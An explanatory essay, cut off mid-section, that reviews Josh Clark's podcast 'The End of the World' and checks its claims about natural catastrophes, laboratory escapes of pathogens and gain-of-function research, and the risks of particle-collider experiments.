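# Josh Clark on natural risks, biotechnology and physics experiments in "The End of the World"

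## The series and its case on natural risks: evidence from Earth's past

*The End of the World with Josh Clark* is a ten-part podcast about how humanity could destroy itself or die out. iHeartRadio and HowStuffWorks released the first three episodes on 7 November 2018 and the other seven on Wednesdays and Fridays up to 5 December. By then Clark had spent ten years co-hosting *Stuff You Should Know*, a general-knowledge podcast with more than 900 million downloads. In iHeartMedia's announcement, *iHeartRadio and HowStuffWorks Announce New iHeartRadio Original Podcast* (2018), he said that making the series had left him believing humanity is "in real danger of going extinct by our own hand soon".

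Clark trained in history and anthropology, according to Big Think, and the series is a layman's account of work by specialists, several of whom he interviews. He draws most on Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, who had been writing about human extinction for about twenty years. Clark acknowledged this influence in early 2019 on *Cosmic Queries*, a question-and-answer edition of astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson's show *StarTalk*, and said he had interviewed Bostrom three times. He described his own job as grinding up academic papers for people who would never read them.

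The episode "X Risks" introduces the central term, existential risk, which comes from Bostrom's field. It means a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing humanity's future potential. *Summary of The Precipice* reports a similar definition of existential catastrophe from the book by Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher whom Clark also interviewed. The definition includes disasters that leave people alive, such as a collapse of civilization with no recovery. Existential risks are natural if humans do not cause them, as with an asteroid impact or a nearby stellar explosion, and anthropogenic if human activity creates them.

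If intelligent life often arose and spread through space, we should have seen signs of it by now, but we haven't. The economist Robin Hanson used the name "Great Filter" for whatever stops lifeless matter from eventually producing a civilization that spreads through space. The filter could be in our past, perhaps because life rarely starts, or in our future, as Clark suspects. On StarTalk he said that intelligent species probably end up destroying themselves because of their intelligence, and he borrowed Carl Sagan's phrase "technological adolescence" for the stage when a species is powerful but not yet wise. Exploding stars and asteroid or comet impacts could also be the filter, depending on how often they destroy young civilizations.

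Clark takes that up in the fourth episode, *Natural Risks*, released on 14 November 2018, with Hanson, Ord and the astrophysicist and science writer Ian O'Neill as guests. The publisher's short notes give the premise, that humans are stuck on Earth and whatever happens to Earth happens to them, and list three dangers: gamma-ray bursts, supernovae and a runaway greenhouse effect. A longer version on Chartable's *Natural Risks* page adds that Earth has been through at least five mass extinctions and that humanity should therefore start working to leave the planet as soon as possible. Clark told Tyson he concludes in the episode that gamma-ray bursts are "quite rare and probably not going to happen".

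### How a distant explosion would kill

A gamma-ray burst is a flash of X-rays and gamma rays that often lasts only seconds. Astronomers see these bursts in distant galaxies and think that at least some come from massive stars, which shoot out narrow beams of radiation as they collapse. In *Did a gamma-ray burst initiate the late Ordovician mass extinction?* (2004), Melott, Lieberman and colleagues worked out what would happen if a burst in our own galaxy, about 6,500 light-years away, were pointed at Earth.

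For ten seconds the top of the atmosphere would receive about 10 kilowatts per square metre, several times the power of sunlight. Only about 0.2% of that energy would reach the ground, and only on the side of the planet facing the burst. It would arrive mostly as UVB, the ultraviolet light that burns skin, at roughly five times the level of a bright sunny day. Tyson gave his listeners a more dramatic account, in which the radiation strips off the ozone layer, reaches the surface and breaks up the molecules of anything not in a cave. PBS's *Extinction by gamma ray burst* is closer to the research in saying that the atmosphere blocks essentially all the gamma rays and X-rays, and that the danger comes from their effect on the air.

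High in the stratosphere, the burst's radiation splits nitrogen molecules, and the loose nitrogen atoms react with oxygen to make nitrogen oxides. These act as catalysts, turning ozone into ordinary oxygen without getting used up, and they stay in the air for several years. Ozone normally absorbs about 98 percent of the sun's biologically damaging ultraviolet light. With less ozone, enough of that light gets through to kill organisms that the burst could not kill directly.

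In *Terrestrial Ozone Depletion Due to a Milky Way Gamma-Ray Burst*, Thomas, Jackman and colleagues modeled the effect of a burst of this strength on the atmosphere. Ozone fell by 35 percent on average worldwide and by 55 percent at some latitudes, and a significant loss lasted more than five years. Halving the ozone roughly triples the UVB at the surface. Melott and colleagues cite work in which increases of only 10 to 30 percent in ultraviolet light killed a variety of organisms, including phytoplankton. These floating cells make oxygen and are the base of the marine food chain, so if enough of them die, animals that the ultraviolet light never reached also go hungry.

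Nitrogen dioxide, one of the nitrogen oxides, is a brown gas that blocks visible light, so the burst could darken and cool the planet while letting more ultraviolet light reach the surface. Nitric acid would fall in the rain. *Gamma-Ray Bursts and the Earth* finds a small benefit in this, since nitrate in the rain would have fertilized the first plants moving onto land.

A supernova, the explosion of a massive star at the end of its life, would damage the ozone layer in the same way, but it would have to be much closer. Melott and colleagues compare their burst with a supernova 8 parsecs (26 light-years) away, which would deliver about a quarter as much energy. That energy would arrive over months, slowly enough for the atmosphere to begin recovering in the meantime. Supernovae are usually considered dangerous within 20 parsecs (65 light-years).

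A runaway greenhouse effect can start without an object from space hitting Earth. Warm oceans give off water vapour, the vapour traps heat, and the heat drives off more vapour. Past a certain threshold, the loop continues until the oceans are gone, which is the standard account of what happened to Venus. The slowly brightening sun will probably push Earth the same way, but Ord says in Clearer Thinking's *How can we save the world?* (2021) that the planet has about another billion habitable years.

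### Did it happen in the Ordovician?

In the longer episode notes, the publisher states as fact that a gamma-ray burst triggered a mass extinction hundreds of millions of years before the dinosaurs died, and that "a meager four percent of all life" survived it. Both claims are wrong, or at least far too strong.

The burst hypothesis concerns the late Ordovician extinction, about 445 million years ago. Physics Today's *Astrophysical phenomena and mass extinctions* (2009) puts the loss there at 60 percent of marine invertebrates, far below 96 percent. The four percent figure seems to come from the end-Permian extinction, about 252 million years ago, for which writers often repeat an upper estimate of 96 percent of marine species lost. If so, the notes combine the suspected cause of one extinction with the death toll of another. Even the Permian figure covers only marine species, so "all life"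 would be wrong there too. Melott and colleagues offered the burst only as a "credible working hypothesis". Clark was more careful about the cause on StarTalk, where he said that scientists are "starting to think" a burst was responsible, although he also said it "basically sterilized" Earth.

Tyson immediately objected that, although the burst was plausible, people had invoked it only after failing to find another reason for so many deaths. That isn't quite right, because geologists already had a cause, which Melott and colleagues accept: the climate cooled fast, ice sheets grew, the sea level fell, and shallow-water habitats disappeared. The puzzle was why an ice age should begin in the middle of a long warm period. Climate models suggested that it needed some outside push, which high levels of nitrogen dioxide in the atmosphere would supply. But other researchers had proposed that the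 burial of organic carbon drew down the greenhouse gases. A narrower version of Tyson's objection still holds, because the burst would explain why the ice age began, but the lack of an established explanation is weak evidence for any particular one.

Melott and colleagues have better evidence in the pattern of which animals died out. Ultraviolet light reaches only metres or tens of metres into water, so it should harm animals that float near the surface more than those that live deep down or under the mud. The fossils roughly fit this pattern. Trilobites with floating larvae were one and a half times as likely to go extinct as those whose larvae lived on the bottom, and the trilobites that floated as adults vanished completely. Burrowing clams did better than clams that lived in the open. But a falling sea level also hits shallow-water animals hardest, so at least part of the pattern would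 appear without a burst. The extinction also came in two pulses, half a million to two million years apart. The chemical effects of a burst clear within years, so it could explain the second pulse only through the climate changes it set off.

In *Late Ordovician geographic patterns of extinction* (2008), Melott and Brian Thomas tested the idea more rigorously. They simulated bursts over four southern latitudes and compared the damage to DNA with extinction rates at different distances from the equator. For most burst positions, the damage peaked near the equator, where the sun is strongest, and did not match the extinction pattern. The damage from a burst south of 75 degrees south, almost over the South Pole, did match. The test could have failed, which is to their credit. But the match requires an unlikely burst position. That polar region covers only about 1.7 percent of the sky, so a burst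 from a random direction would fall there about one time in sixty, and the 2004 paper had already called a purely polar burst "highly improbable".

A nearby supernova is now a competing astrophysical explanation. In *A census of OB stars within 1 kpc*, Quintana, Wright and Martínez García (2025) catalogued 24,706 hot, massive stars within about 3,300 light-years of the sun. They simulated how such a population forms and dies, and estimated that 2 to 2.5 supernovae occur per billion years within 20 parsecs (about 65 light-years) of us. They note that this rate is consistent with a supernova having caused the late Ordovician extinction, the late Devonian extinction 372 million years ago, or both, since each came with an ice age that ozone loss might have contributed to.

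"Consistent" is accurate, but the consistency is weak evidence. At their rate, about one such explosion would be expected in the last 500 million years, with a chance of roughly two in three that there was at least one. The rate doesn't show that a supernova happened in the Ordovician, or that the event was a supernova rather than a gamma-ray burst, for which Melott and colleagues estimate a similar frequency. Supernovae are easier to trace because they leave fallout. Quintana and colleagues list iron-60, a radioactive form of iron found in lunar samples, Antarctic snow and the deep-sea crust, as evidence of explosions in the last several million years. Nobody has offered a similar residue for the proposed Ordovician gamma-ray burst.

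The estimated rates still support Clark's conclusion that such events are rare. Melott and colleagues' cautious estimate is one dangerous burst about every 500 million years, or a one in 5 million chance per century. For supernovae, the chance is about one in 4 million per century. Ord's figures for the coming century are lower, at about one in 50 million for each. The risk for the next century can differ from the average because we can check which stars are close to exploding. *Unveiling the Milky Way with a Gaia DR3 census of OB-type stars* (2026) identifies six candidates within 125 parsecs, a generous limit for any harm to life on Earth, none of which is expected to explode in the next 5 million years.

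### What 200,000 years of survival can show

Adding up known dangers has a weakness, because the list may be incomplete. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) instead start from the fact that *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years. They ask how high the yearly risk from all natural causes together, including unknown ones, could have been given that survival.

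Suppose the risk is constant at a rate μ per year. The chance of surviving t years is then e^(−μt). With a yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 and 200,000 years to get through, μt is 14.3, and the chance of making it comes to about 0.6 in a million. So a rate that high is very hard to square with our being around. At 1 in 87,000, μt is 2.3 and the chance is one in ten, which is why the authors say only that the true rate is "likely" below that. (These are the chances of our record given a certain rate. How probable the rate itself is depends also on what one thought beforehand.)

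Longer records give tighter limits. A Moroccan fossil that may count as a modern human is about 315,000 years old, and starting the record there lowers the firm limit from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 22,800. Counting the whole genus *Homo*, at 2 million years, lowers the firm limit to 1 in 140,000 and the likely limit to 1 in 870,000.

The firm limit of 1 in 14,000 per year is about 1 in 140 per century, which would still allow a high risk of extinction. The reassurance comes mainly from the longer record of the genus, which gives a likely limit of about 1 in 8,700 per century. These limits also assume that natural dangers are no worse for us than they were for our ancestors. That is easy to believe of asteroids but harder to believe of a new disease, which may start in an animal but can now cross the world by plane in a day.

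A more philosophical objection is that any species that studies its own past will find an unbroken record of survival, whether its world is safe or dangerous, because it would not exist if its ancestors had died out. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) applies this argument to impacts such as the one that killed the dinosaurs and concludes that "we tend to underestimate the true catastrophic risk".

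Snyder-Beattie and colleagues model this objection. They suppose that a species has to pass some further step, such as language or science, before it can study its own history. If species typically last 1,000 years and the step normally takes a million, almost every species dies out before reaching it. The few that reach it happen to do so early, after about 1,000 years on average, so their scientists would find a history about 1,000 years long, whereas ours find one of 200,000 years. Survivorship alone guarantees some record of survival, but not a long one. When the step comes by chance at a steady rate, correcting for the bias moves the firm limit only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000, however slow the step, and the looser limit from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000.

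The authors acknowledge a weakness in this reply. If observers could appear only after a fixed wait of, for example, 195,000 years, every species that produced observers would find that it had survived at least that long, and our own record would tell us almost nothing. They think this is implausible, because biological and cultural change always involves some chance. The objection also requires a lot of luck. With a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of surviving a fixed 200,000 years is, by their formula, about one in 485 million (they print one in 200 million). Someone who accepts that our ancestors were that lucky has little reason to deny that they could have been lucky enough to develop science early. Certainty isn't possible here, but the fixed wait does look like an assumption made to save the objection.

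Ord also uses evidence that doesn't depend on our having survived. The record of impacts on the Moon would look the same whether or not anyone on Earth had lived to see it. He also says that other species typically last about a million years, and that sample isn't limited to species that produced scientists. From this evidence he estimates that all natural risks together come to about 1 in 10,000 per century. Ord co-wrote the survival study and is Clark's guest, so his agreement with both is not independent support, but his estimate is close to what the record of the genus allows.

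Hardly any of that total comes from the dangers named in the episode notes. Ord thinks supervolcanoes are the largest known natural risk. The last very large one, Toba in Sumatra, erupted about 74,000 years ago, and some researchers once thought it had reduced humanity to about a thousand people, but the evidence for that has not held up. An asteroid like the one that killed the dinosaurs hits Earth about once every 100 million years. Because astronomers have searched nearly all of the sky where one could be, Ord puts the chance of such an impact in the coming century at about one in 150 million.

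At a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century, a civilization would last about a million years on average before a natural disaster ended it. That is ample time to build spacecraft, so if a Great Filter does lie ahead of us, natural disasters of the kind Earth has known are a poor candidate for it. The low risk also makes the episode's advice to leave Earth as soon as possible hard to justify by natural risks alone. Settlements elsewhere would protect the species against an asteroid or a supervolcano. They would offer less protection against a gamma-ray burst, because a beam from thousands of light-years away would also hit Mars, although settlers there would already be living under shelter and would have no ozone layer to lose. Zach Weinersmith, who has written a book on the difficulties of settling space, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse* that settling space won't help with threats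 to civilization any time soon. Ord's far higher estimate of the risk from human-made dangers is a better reason to hurry, though settlers could take those dangers with them.

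## Biotechnology: evidence from experiments and laboratory accidents

Humanity's long survival can't be used to estimate the risk from biotechnology, because scientists have been altering the genes of microbes only since the 1970s. In the "Biotechnology" episode, released on 21 November 2018, Clark relies instead on a few alarming experiments and a history of laboratory accidents. He argues that accidents are common, that oversight is weak, and that high-containment laboratories (biosafety levels 3 and 4, the two strictest) are growing in number, with no one keeping count. He concludes that a dangerous microbe is more likely to escape by accident than to be released by terrorists, and he finds this danger more obvious than the one from AI.

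Both of his guests criticize the laboratories. Lynn Klotz, of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation in Washington, calculates the odds of an escape. Beth Willis, who lives near the US Army's laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland, objects to the secrecy around such places.

### The experiments

Jackson, Ramsay and colleagues, an Australian team that had been looking for a way to control mouse numbers, reported in *Expression of mouse interleukin-4 by a recombinant ectromelia virus* (2001) that they had made mousepox much deadlier. Clark says that every mouse died, but that was true only of one group of ten unvaccinated mice. A little over 60 percent of the mice already vaccinated against mousepox died, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research Module 4.0*.

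This was already worrying because the vaccine should have protected the mice. Mousepox is related to smallpox, and people feared that a similar change would let smallpox get past its vaccine too, though a result in mice doesn't establish that. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* recounts that the Australian government thought publishing was safer, largely because another group might otherwise make the same kind of change without realising what could happen.

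A longer argument followed two studies of H5N1, a bird flu that has killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it but rarely passes between people. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin and Tokyo produced versions of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. They wanted to know which genetic changes health officials should watch for in wild viruses. Experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger abilities are called gain-of-function research. *COVID-19 and the gain of function debates* describes how a US advisory board asked for a halt to publication, fearing that the details would help someone build a weapon. *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* identifies an accidental release as the other main worry.

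In January 2012 the researchers agreed to stop for 60 days. Clark says the moratorium lasted two years, but *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* records that they ended it after one. A separate pause in US government funding, which also covered the SARS and MERS viruses, lasted from October 2014 to December 2017.

Berger (2024) recounts how Canadian researchers told a World Health Organization committee in 2016 that they had synthesized horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, in six months for $100,000. The work alarmed people because it suggested that someone might one day make smallpox without access to either of the two laboratories that officially hold it. The company behind the project hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, but critics doubted that the project would ever lead to one.

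### The accidents

Clark's accident stories support his general point, although he gets some of the details wrong. Janet Parker, a photographer at Birmingham University's medical school, caught smallpox in August 1978 and is the last person known to have died of it. Hansard (1978), the record of the British Parliament, confirms that scientists were studying the virus in the building where she worked. The official inquiry, published as Shooter's *Report of the Investigation into the Cause of the 1978 Birmingham Smallpox Occurrence* (1980), concluded that the virus had probably travelled up a service duct from the floor below. Experts later disputed this in court, and the university won its case.

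Clark says it was the photographer's mother who died. The mother did catch smallpox, but she recovered, according to the Birmingham Post. Clark may have confused her with a victim of the 2004 SARS outbreak in Beijing. UN News' *Human transmission of SARS in latest cases broken, UN health agency says* reports that a young laboratory researcher fell ill there and that her mother, who had nursed her, died.

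He also says that the Beijing leak reached Hong Kong and Canada, but those places had their outbreaks during the natural epidemic of 2003. The CDC's *SARS Update* (2004) traces all nine cases in the later outbreak, seven in Beijing and two in Anhui province, and found no spread abroad. The cases were two graduate students at the National Institute of Virology, the mother of one student, a nurse who had cared for that student, and five people who had been in close contact with the nurse.

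The outbreak was still a serious failure. The first student fell ill in late March, but the authorities did not report SARS until 22 April. Neither student is known to have worked directly with the live virus. The World Health Organization acknowledged in a statement, included in USINFO's *China's Latest SARS Outbreak Has Ended, U.N. Health Agency Says* (2004), that investigators had found no single source or mistake. Fleck, in *SARS outbreak over, but concerns for lab safety remain*, counts it as the third of four laboratory-linked SARS outbreaks since July 2003.

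Clark's other Cold War example was deadlier. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people downwind. But anthrax hardly ever passes from one person to another, so it could not start a pandemic.

Clark thinks that we could contain smallpox but not influenza, and the biology supports him. People with smallpox infect others mainly once they are visibly ill, and the vaccine still helps within a few days of exposure, so health workers have time to trace and vaccinate a patient's contacts. Influenza can spread from people who don't yet feel sick, and it passes from one person to the next within days. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, note that no one has ever stopped a readily transmissible influenza from going global once it was widespread.

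One influenza pandemic may have come from research. The strain that appeared in 1977 was almost identical to strains from around 1950. A virus circulating all that time would have changed, so this one had probably been kept in a freezer. Klotz and Sylvester (2014) list it among outbreaks that began in laboratories in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*. Fouchier (2015) answers in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that nobody knows what happened, and that scientists at the time were also testing flu strains on people. But if the pandemic came from a vaccine trial that went wrong, research would still have caused it.

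The figure of 639 releases from US laboratories between 2004 and 2010 is correct, and Cossins gives it in *Dude, Where's My SARS?* It sounds worse than it is because the Federal Select Agent Program's *Report of Theft, Loss, or Release of Select Agents and Toxins* (2012) counts any exposure of a worker as a release, as well as any escape past the primary barriers around the microbe. According to CIDRAP's *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* (2013), these releases led to 11 infections, none of which was fatal or spread to anyone else. The number of reports rose from 16 in the first year to 269 in the last, probably because officials had told more laboratories about the duty to report.

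CDC officials pointed out that the infection rate, 1.6 per 10,000 authorized workers a year, was about a tenth of the illness rate in other research workplaces. That comparison is fair to the workers, but Clark is worried about pandemics, which most workplace illnesses can't start. His complaint that nobody is counting the laboratories has some support. When Klotz and Sylvester asked the CDC how many level 3 laboratories were on its register, they did not get a number.

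### Klotz's 27 percent

The episode's most striking number is Klotz's estimate of 27 percent for ten laboratories working for ten years. A listener could easily take this for the chance that a virus escapes. If each laboratory has a yearly chance p of an escape, the chance of at least one escape in those 100 laboratory-years is

1 − (1 − p)^100

and a result of 27 percent would mean that p is about 0.3 percent. But Klotz and Sylvester obtained the number differently. It is their worst-case chance of a pandemic.

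They estimated p in two ways. US records showed four infections in level 3 laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 percent a year, which gives an 18 percent chance of at least one escape. The true rate is probably higher, because the 2,044 includes laboratories at other safety levels. For the worst case, they used a government estimate of a 70 percent chance of an escape over 50 years at a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas. That is 2.4 percent a year, which gives a 91 percent chance of at least one escape from the ten laboratories. They multiplied 91 percent by 30 percent, their highest estimate of the chance that one infected worker starts a pandemic, and got 27 percent.

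Their lower inputs give a far smaller chance of a pandemic. They estimate that an infected worker has a 1 to 30 percent chance of starting one, which, combined with the 18 percent figure for an escape, gives 0.2 to 5 percent. The Kansas estimate is also a poor match because it was for foot-and-mouth disease, which infects livestock. The government later cut that estimate to 0.11 percent over 50 years, although the National Research Council thought the new figure was far too optimistic.

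The calculation also has a mistake in the other direction. At 2.4 percent a year, 100 laboratory-years would bring two or three escapes on average, each with its own chance of starting a pandemic, but the multiplication allows for only one. With every escape counted, the worst-case inputs give about 51 percent. The result can range from 0.2 to 51 percent depending on the inputs, so it is too uncertain to quote as one number. Klotz (2019) later put the chance that an escape starts a pandemic at 5 to 40 percent, but admitted that we don't know how deadly or contagious these viruses would be in people.

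### Once in 33 billion years?

Lipsitch and Inglesby start from the same 0.2 percent a year. They multiply it by a 5 to 60 percent chance that the infection spreads around the world, which gives a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of a pandemic per laboratory per year. Over 100 laboratory-years, the chance is 1 to 10 percent.

Fouchier thinks these calculations ignore how his laboratory works. None of the reported US infections involved a virus, he notes, so he starts from less than one infection per 70,000 worker-years. He divides this by ten for airtight cabinets, training and other precautions, then reduces it again because his staff are vaccinated and take antiviral drugs after any possible exposure. With ten workers, he expects less than one infection in a million years. He then divides the chance of onward spread by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would shed less virus, by another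 100 for quarantine, and by two because the virus is adapted to ferrets. He therefore estimates that an infection would spread beyond the worker less than once in 33 billion years.

In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby call the factor of ten arbitrary and object to the factors of 100 as well. They think that vaccines and drugs would make an infected worker five to eight times less infectious, at best. They also point out that seeing no viral infections does not mean the risk is close to zero. By a standard statistical rule, no cases in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a rate of up to 3 in 2,044, or about 0.15 percent a year, which is not far below the figure that Fouchier wanted to replace. And in three recent accidents at the CDC, staff sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory because they believed it was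 harmless, so that laboratory's precautions could not protect the people who worked where the material was sent.

Multiplying the safeguards' probabilities of failure is also risky because the safeguards can fail together. A worker who doesn't notice an exposure takes no drug and goes home instead of into quarantine. In *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019), Klotz argues that human error caused 67 percent of the incidents with possible exposures in one set of US data and 79 percent in another, and that such errors have little to do with which microbe is being handled. Seven years of American records can't support a figure of 33 billion years, even though Fouchier's laboratory may well be much safer than average.

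He has a better argument for doing the research at all. Influenza pandemics have arisen about every 30 years over the last century, so he expects the next one to come from nature and thinks it would help to know which mutations to look for. The CDC has used findings from the ferret studies to decide where to send teams in Cambodia and to judge the threat from another bird flu, H7N9.

Lipsitch and Inglesby reply that nobody knows whether those decisions were better as a result. The 2009 pandemic strain lacked a mutation that experts had treated as a warning sign, and no one has identified a pandemic strain in advance. They add that the same money could pay for safer research, surveillance or better vaccines, so the benefits need to exceed those of the alternatives.

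Fouchier also has trouble defending both the safety and the usefulness of the work. He once called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". By 2015 he was stressing that it would probably spread less well in people, and that no ferret had died after catching it through the air. There were only six such ferrets, so the true death rate could have been as high as 46 percent. But if ferret viruses often turn out to be harmless to people, they are a poor guide to which wild viruses are dangerous. In Lipsitch and Inglesby's example, three out of four altered viruses are harmless to people, which would cut the risk to a quarter but make three out of four warnings false.

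### From a pandemic to an existential catastrophe

Even a terrible pandemic would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. In Lipsitch and Inglesby's worst case, a virus infects 38 percent of the world's population and kills 60 percent of those infected. In a population of 7 billion, that would be about 1.6 billion deaths (they give 1.4 billion). It would be the worst disaster in history, but more than three quarters of humanity would survive.

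An escape would lead to an existential catastrophe only if several more things went wrong, each with its own probability. The table covers the ten laboratories over ten years, starting from Klotz and Sylvester's highest and lowest inputs. The values for the last three steps are made up because nobody has measured them.

| What has to happen | Highest inputs | Lowest inputs |
|---|---|---|
| A virus escapes at least once | 91% | 18% |
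| The escape starts a pandemic | 27% | 0.18% |
| The virus is close to the worst case (assume 1 in 10) | 2.7% | 0.018% |
| Civilization collapses (assume 1 in 100) | 0.027% | 0.00018% |
| It never recovers (assume 1 in 10) | about 1 in 37,000 | about 1 in 5.6 million |

Someone who thinks modern societies are fragile could choose higher values, but going straight from 27 percent to the end of the world amounts to setting all three to 100 percent. The highest result is still not negligible, since over a century it would come to about 1 in 3,700, which is more than Ord's estimate for all natural risks together.

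Clark's comparison of accidents with terrorism needs the same care. Accidents may well be more common than attacks, but an accident releases whatever is in the laboratory, whereas an attacker means to do harm. Accidents could therefore be less likely than attacks to end civilization. The case for caution does not depend on extinction, however, because Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply an average of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does the riskiest flu research.

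COVID-19, which appeared about a year after the episode, was the kind of virus Clark feared, a respiratory virus that spreads before people feel ill. The World Health Organization estimates that it caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, but the pandemic did not come close to ending civilization.

Most experts think that the virus behind COVID-19 probably came from an animal, but they can't rule out a laboratory accident, partly because China has not shared all the relevant records. If it was an accident, research would have caused two modern pandemics instead of one, assuming that the 1977 flu counts. That would roughly double an estimate of the risk based on past pandemics, but Klotz's and Fouchier's estimates differ by far more. The case for safer laboratories was strong before COVID-19 and would remain strong even if the virus were proved to have a natural origin.

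### Clark's safeguards

Clark wants companies that sell custom DNA to screen their customers' orders. Many large suppliers already do this voluntarily. A 2024 US framework required scientists with federal grants to buy only from suppliers that screen, but it did not cover private buyers. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a revision within 90 days, and the deadline passed without one.

He also wants experts to review dangerous experiments before anyone funds them. The United States already had a version of such a review when the episode came out. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the government ended its funding pause in December 2017 by introducing a review for work that strengthens potential pandemic pathogens, which are microbes that could spread widely among people and cause serious disease. But in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight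 and Implementation*, Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) still asked the government to make the process open and publish its reviews in advance.

This supports Willis's complaint about secrecy, although the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick has posted some of its safety figures. For 2010, it reported 34 incidents and no illnesses in 40,631 entries to its level 3 laboratories.

A broader US review policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, Trump signed the order that also sent back the DNA rules. It cut off federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China and other countries with weak oversight, and suspended such research in the United States until the White House wrote a new policy. The National Institutes of Health then suspended dozens of projects. The new policy was due within 120 days, but that deadline passed too, leaving scientists unsure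 what the ban covered.

The international regulator Clark hopes for does not exist. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons, but it has no inspectors and does not set safety rules for peaceful research. National funding rules can't substitute for one. The horsepox researchers worked in Canada with a private company's backing, so even a strict American rule on federal grants would not have stopped them.

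## Physics experiments: evidence from theory and from cosmic rays

Laboratory accidents can be counted, but no particle collider has ever caused a disaster, so the evidence about collider risks comes from physical theory and from similar collisions in nature. In *Physics Experiments*, released on 23 November 2018, Clark presents the dilemma that we can't understand the universe without experimenting on it, but can't say whether an experiment is safe until we have done it. He interviews the particle physicists Don Lincoln and Daniel Whiteson, the cosmologist Ben Shlaer, and Eric Johnson, a law professor who has written about the risks of such experiments.

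A collider drives two beams of particles into each other at nearly the speed of light, and the energy of the crash turns into new particles. The two relevant machines are the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven in New York and the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's safety report, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice et al., 2008), compares the energy of one LHC collision to that of two colliding mosquitoes. The LHC collision is unusual because its energy is packed into a space smaller than an atom's nucleus.

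### Strangelets, black holes and vacuum decay

Physicists were already considering collider disasters in 1983, when Piet Hut and Martin Rees wrote a paper on vacuum decay. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg trace the standard safety argument back to that paper. Clark, however, says that nobody had seriously suggested a collider could end the world until 1999, when a reader asked Scientific American whether RHIC might make a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek dismissed black holes in his reply but mentioned strangelets, and newspapers picked up the story. According to the National Academies, Brookhaven's director then appointed four physicists to review the danger.

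A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of matter containing up, down and strange quarks in roughly equal numbers. Ordinary nuclei contain only up and down quarks. If strange matter had less energy than ordinary matter, a strangelet might convert every nucleus it touched and keep growing until it had converted the whole Earth. Clark says this would lower the energy of the Earth's matter but increase its mass. But by E = mc², which he quotes in the same episode, matter that loses energy also loses mass.

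Clark doesn't explain why most physicists stopped worrying. A collider could cause a disaster only if strange matter is more stable than ordinary nuclei, the collider can make a strangelet, and the strangelet doesn't have a positive charge. In *(Don't fear) the strangelet*, an essay on LessWrong, djbinder (2026) puts the chance that strange matter is more stable at 5 percent. Most calculations also suggest that strangelets would be positive, in which case they would repel nuclei, which are positive too.

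Ellis and colleagues compare making a strangelet in a collider to making an ice cube in a furnace. RHIC's collisions reach about 1.6 trillion degrees, and a few tens of billions would be enough to break a strangelet apart. LHC collisions are at least as hot and leave a lower density of the protons and neutrons needed to build one. Heavy cosmic-ray nuclei have struck the Moon for billions of years without converting it into strange matter. *Strangelets do not exist on the Moon* (Physics Today, 2009) reports that researchers who searched lunar soil found no strangelets.

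Microscopic black holes require more speculative physics. Under Einstein's theory in ordinary space, gravity between two particles is far too weak for the LHC to make a black hole. Some theories add extra dimensions that gravity can spread into but the other forces can't. Gravity would then seem weak to us but become strong at very short distances. Clark describes the LHC as a possible "black hole factory" that makes one every second. The phrase comes from Steven Giddings and Scott Thomas's 2001 paper *High Energy Colliders as Black Hole Factories*, in which the LHC makes black holes only if gravity becomes strong at about 1 TeV (a trillion electronvolts), an energy within its reach. Clark says the machine could make black holes if "any" of the theories with extra dimensions is correct, but in many versions gravity becomes strong only at energies far beyond the LHC's reach.

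Vacuum decay involves the Higgs field, which fills all of space and gives particles their mass. Clark compares the field to a puddle in a valley, with a lower valley on the other side of the hill. If the field slipped into the lower valley somewhere, particles there would change mass and atoms would fall apart. This bubble of new vacuum would spread at nearly the speed of light. Very small bubbles shrink because forming the wall takes more energy than the inside releases. In 1980 Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia called the process "the ultimate ecological catastrophe", in a passage that djbinder quotes in a companion essay, *Destroying the universe*. They found that the inside of the bubble would probably collapse, so no new kind of life could develop there.

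Clark states as fact that the Higgs field is metastable, meaning that a lower-energy state exists. The Standard Model, the main theory of particles and forces, predicts this from current measurements, but only if it still holds at energies far beyond any experiment. In *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) asked 20 physicists how likely metastability was. Their answers ranged from about 0 to 95 percent and averaged 45.6 percent.

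### From weak collisions to white dwarfs

Clark presents the safety case as a series of arguments that each turned out to have a flaw. In 1999 Wilczek could say that RHIC's collisions were too weak to make a black hole. The LHC's collisions are much stronger, so CERN needed another argument.

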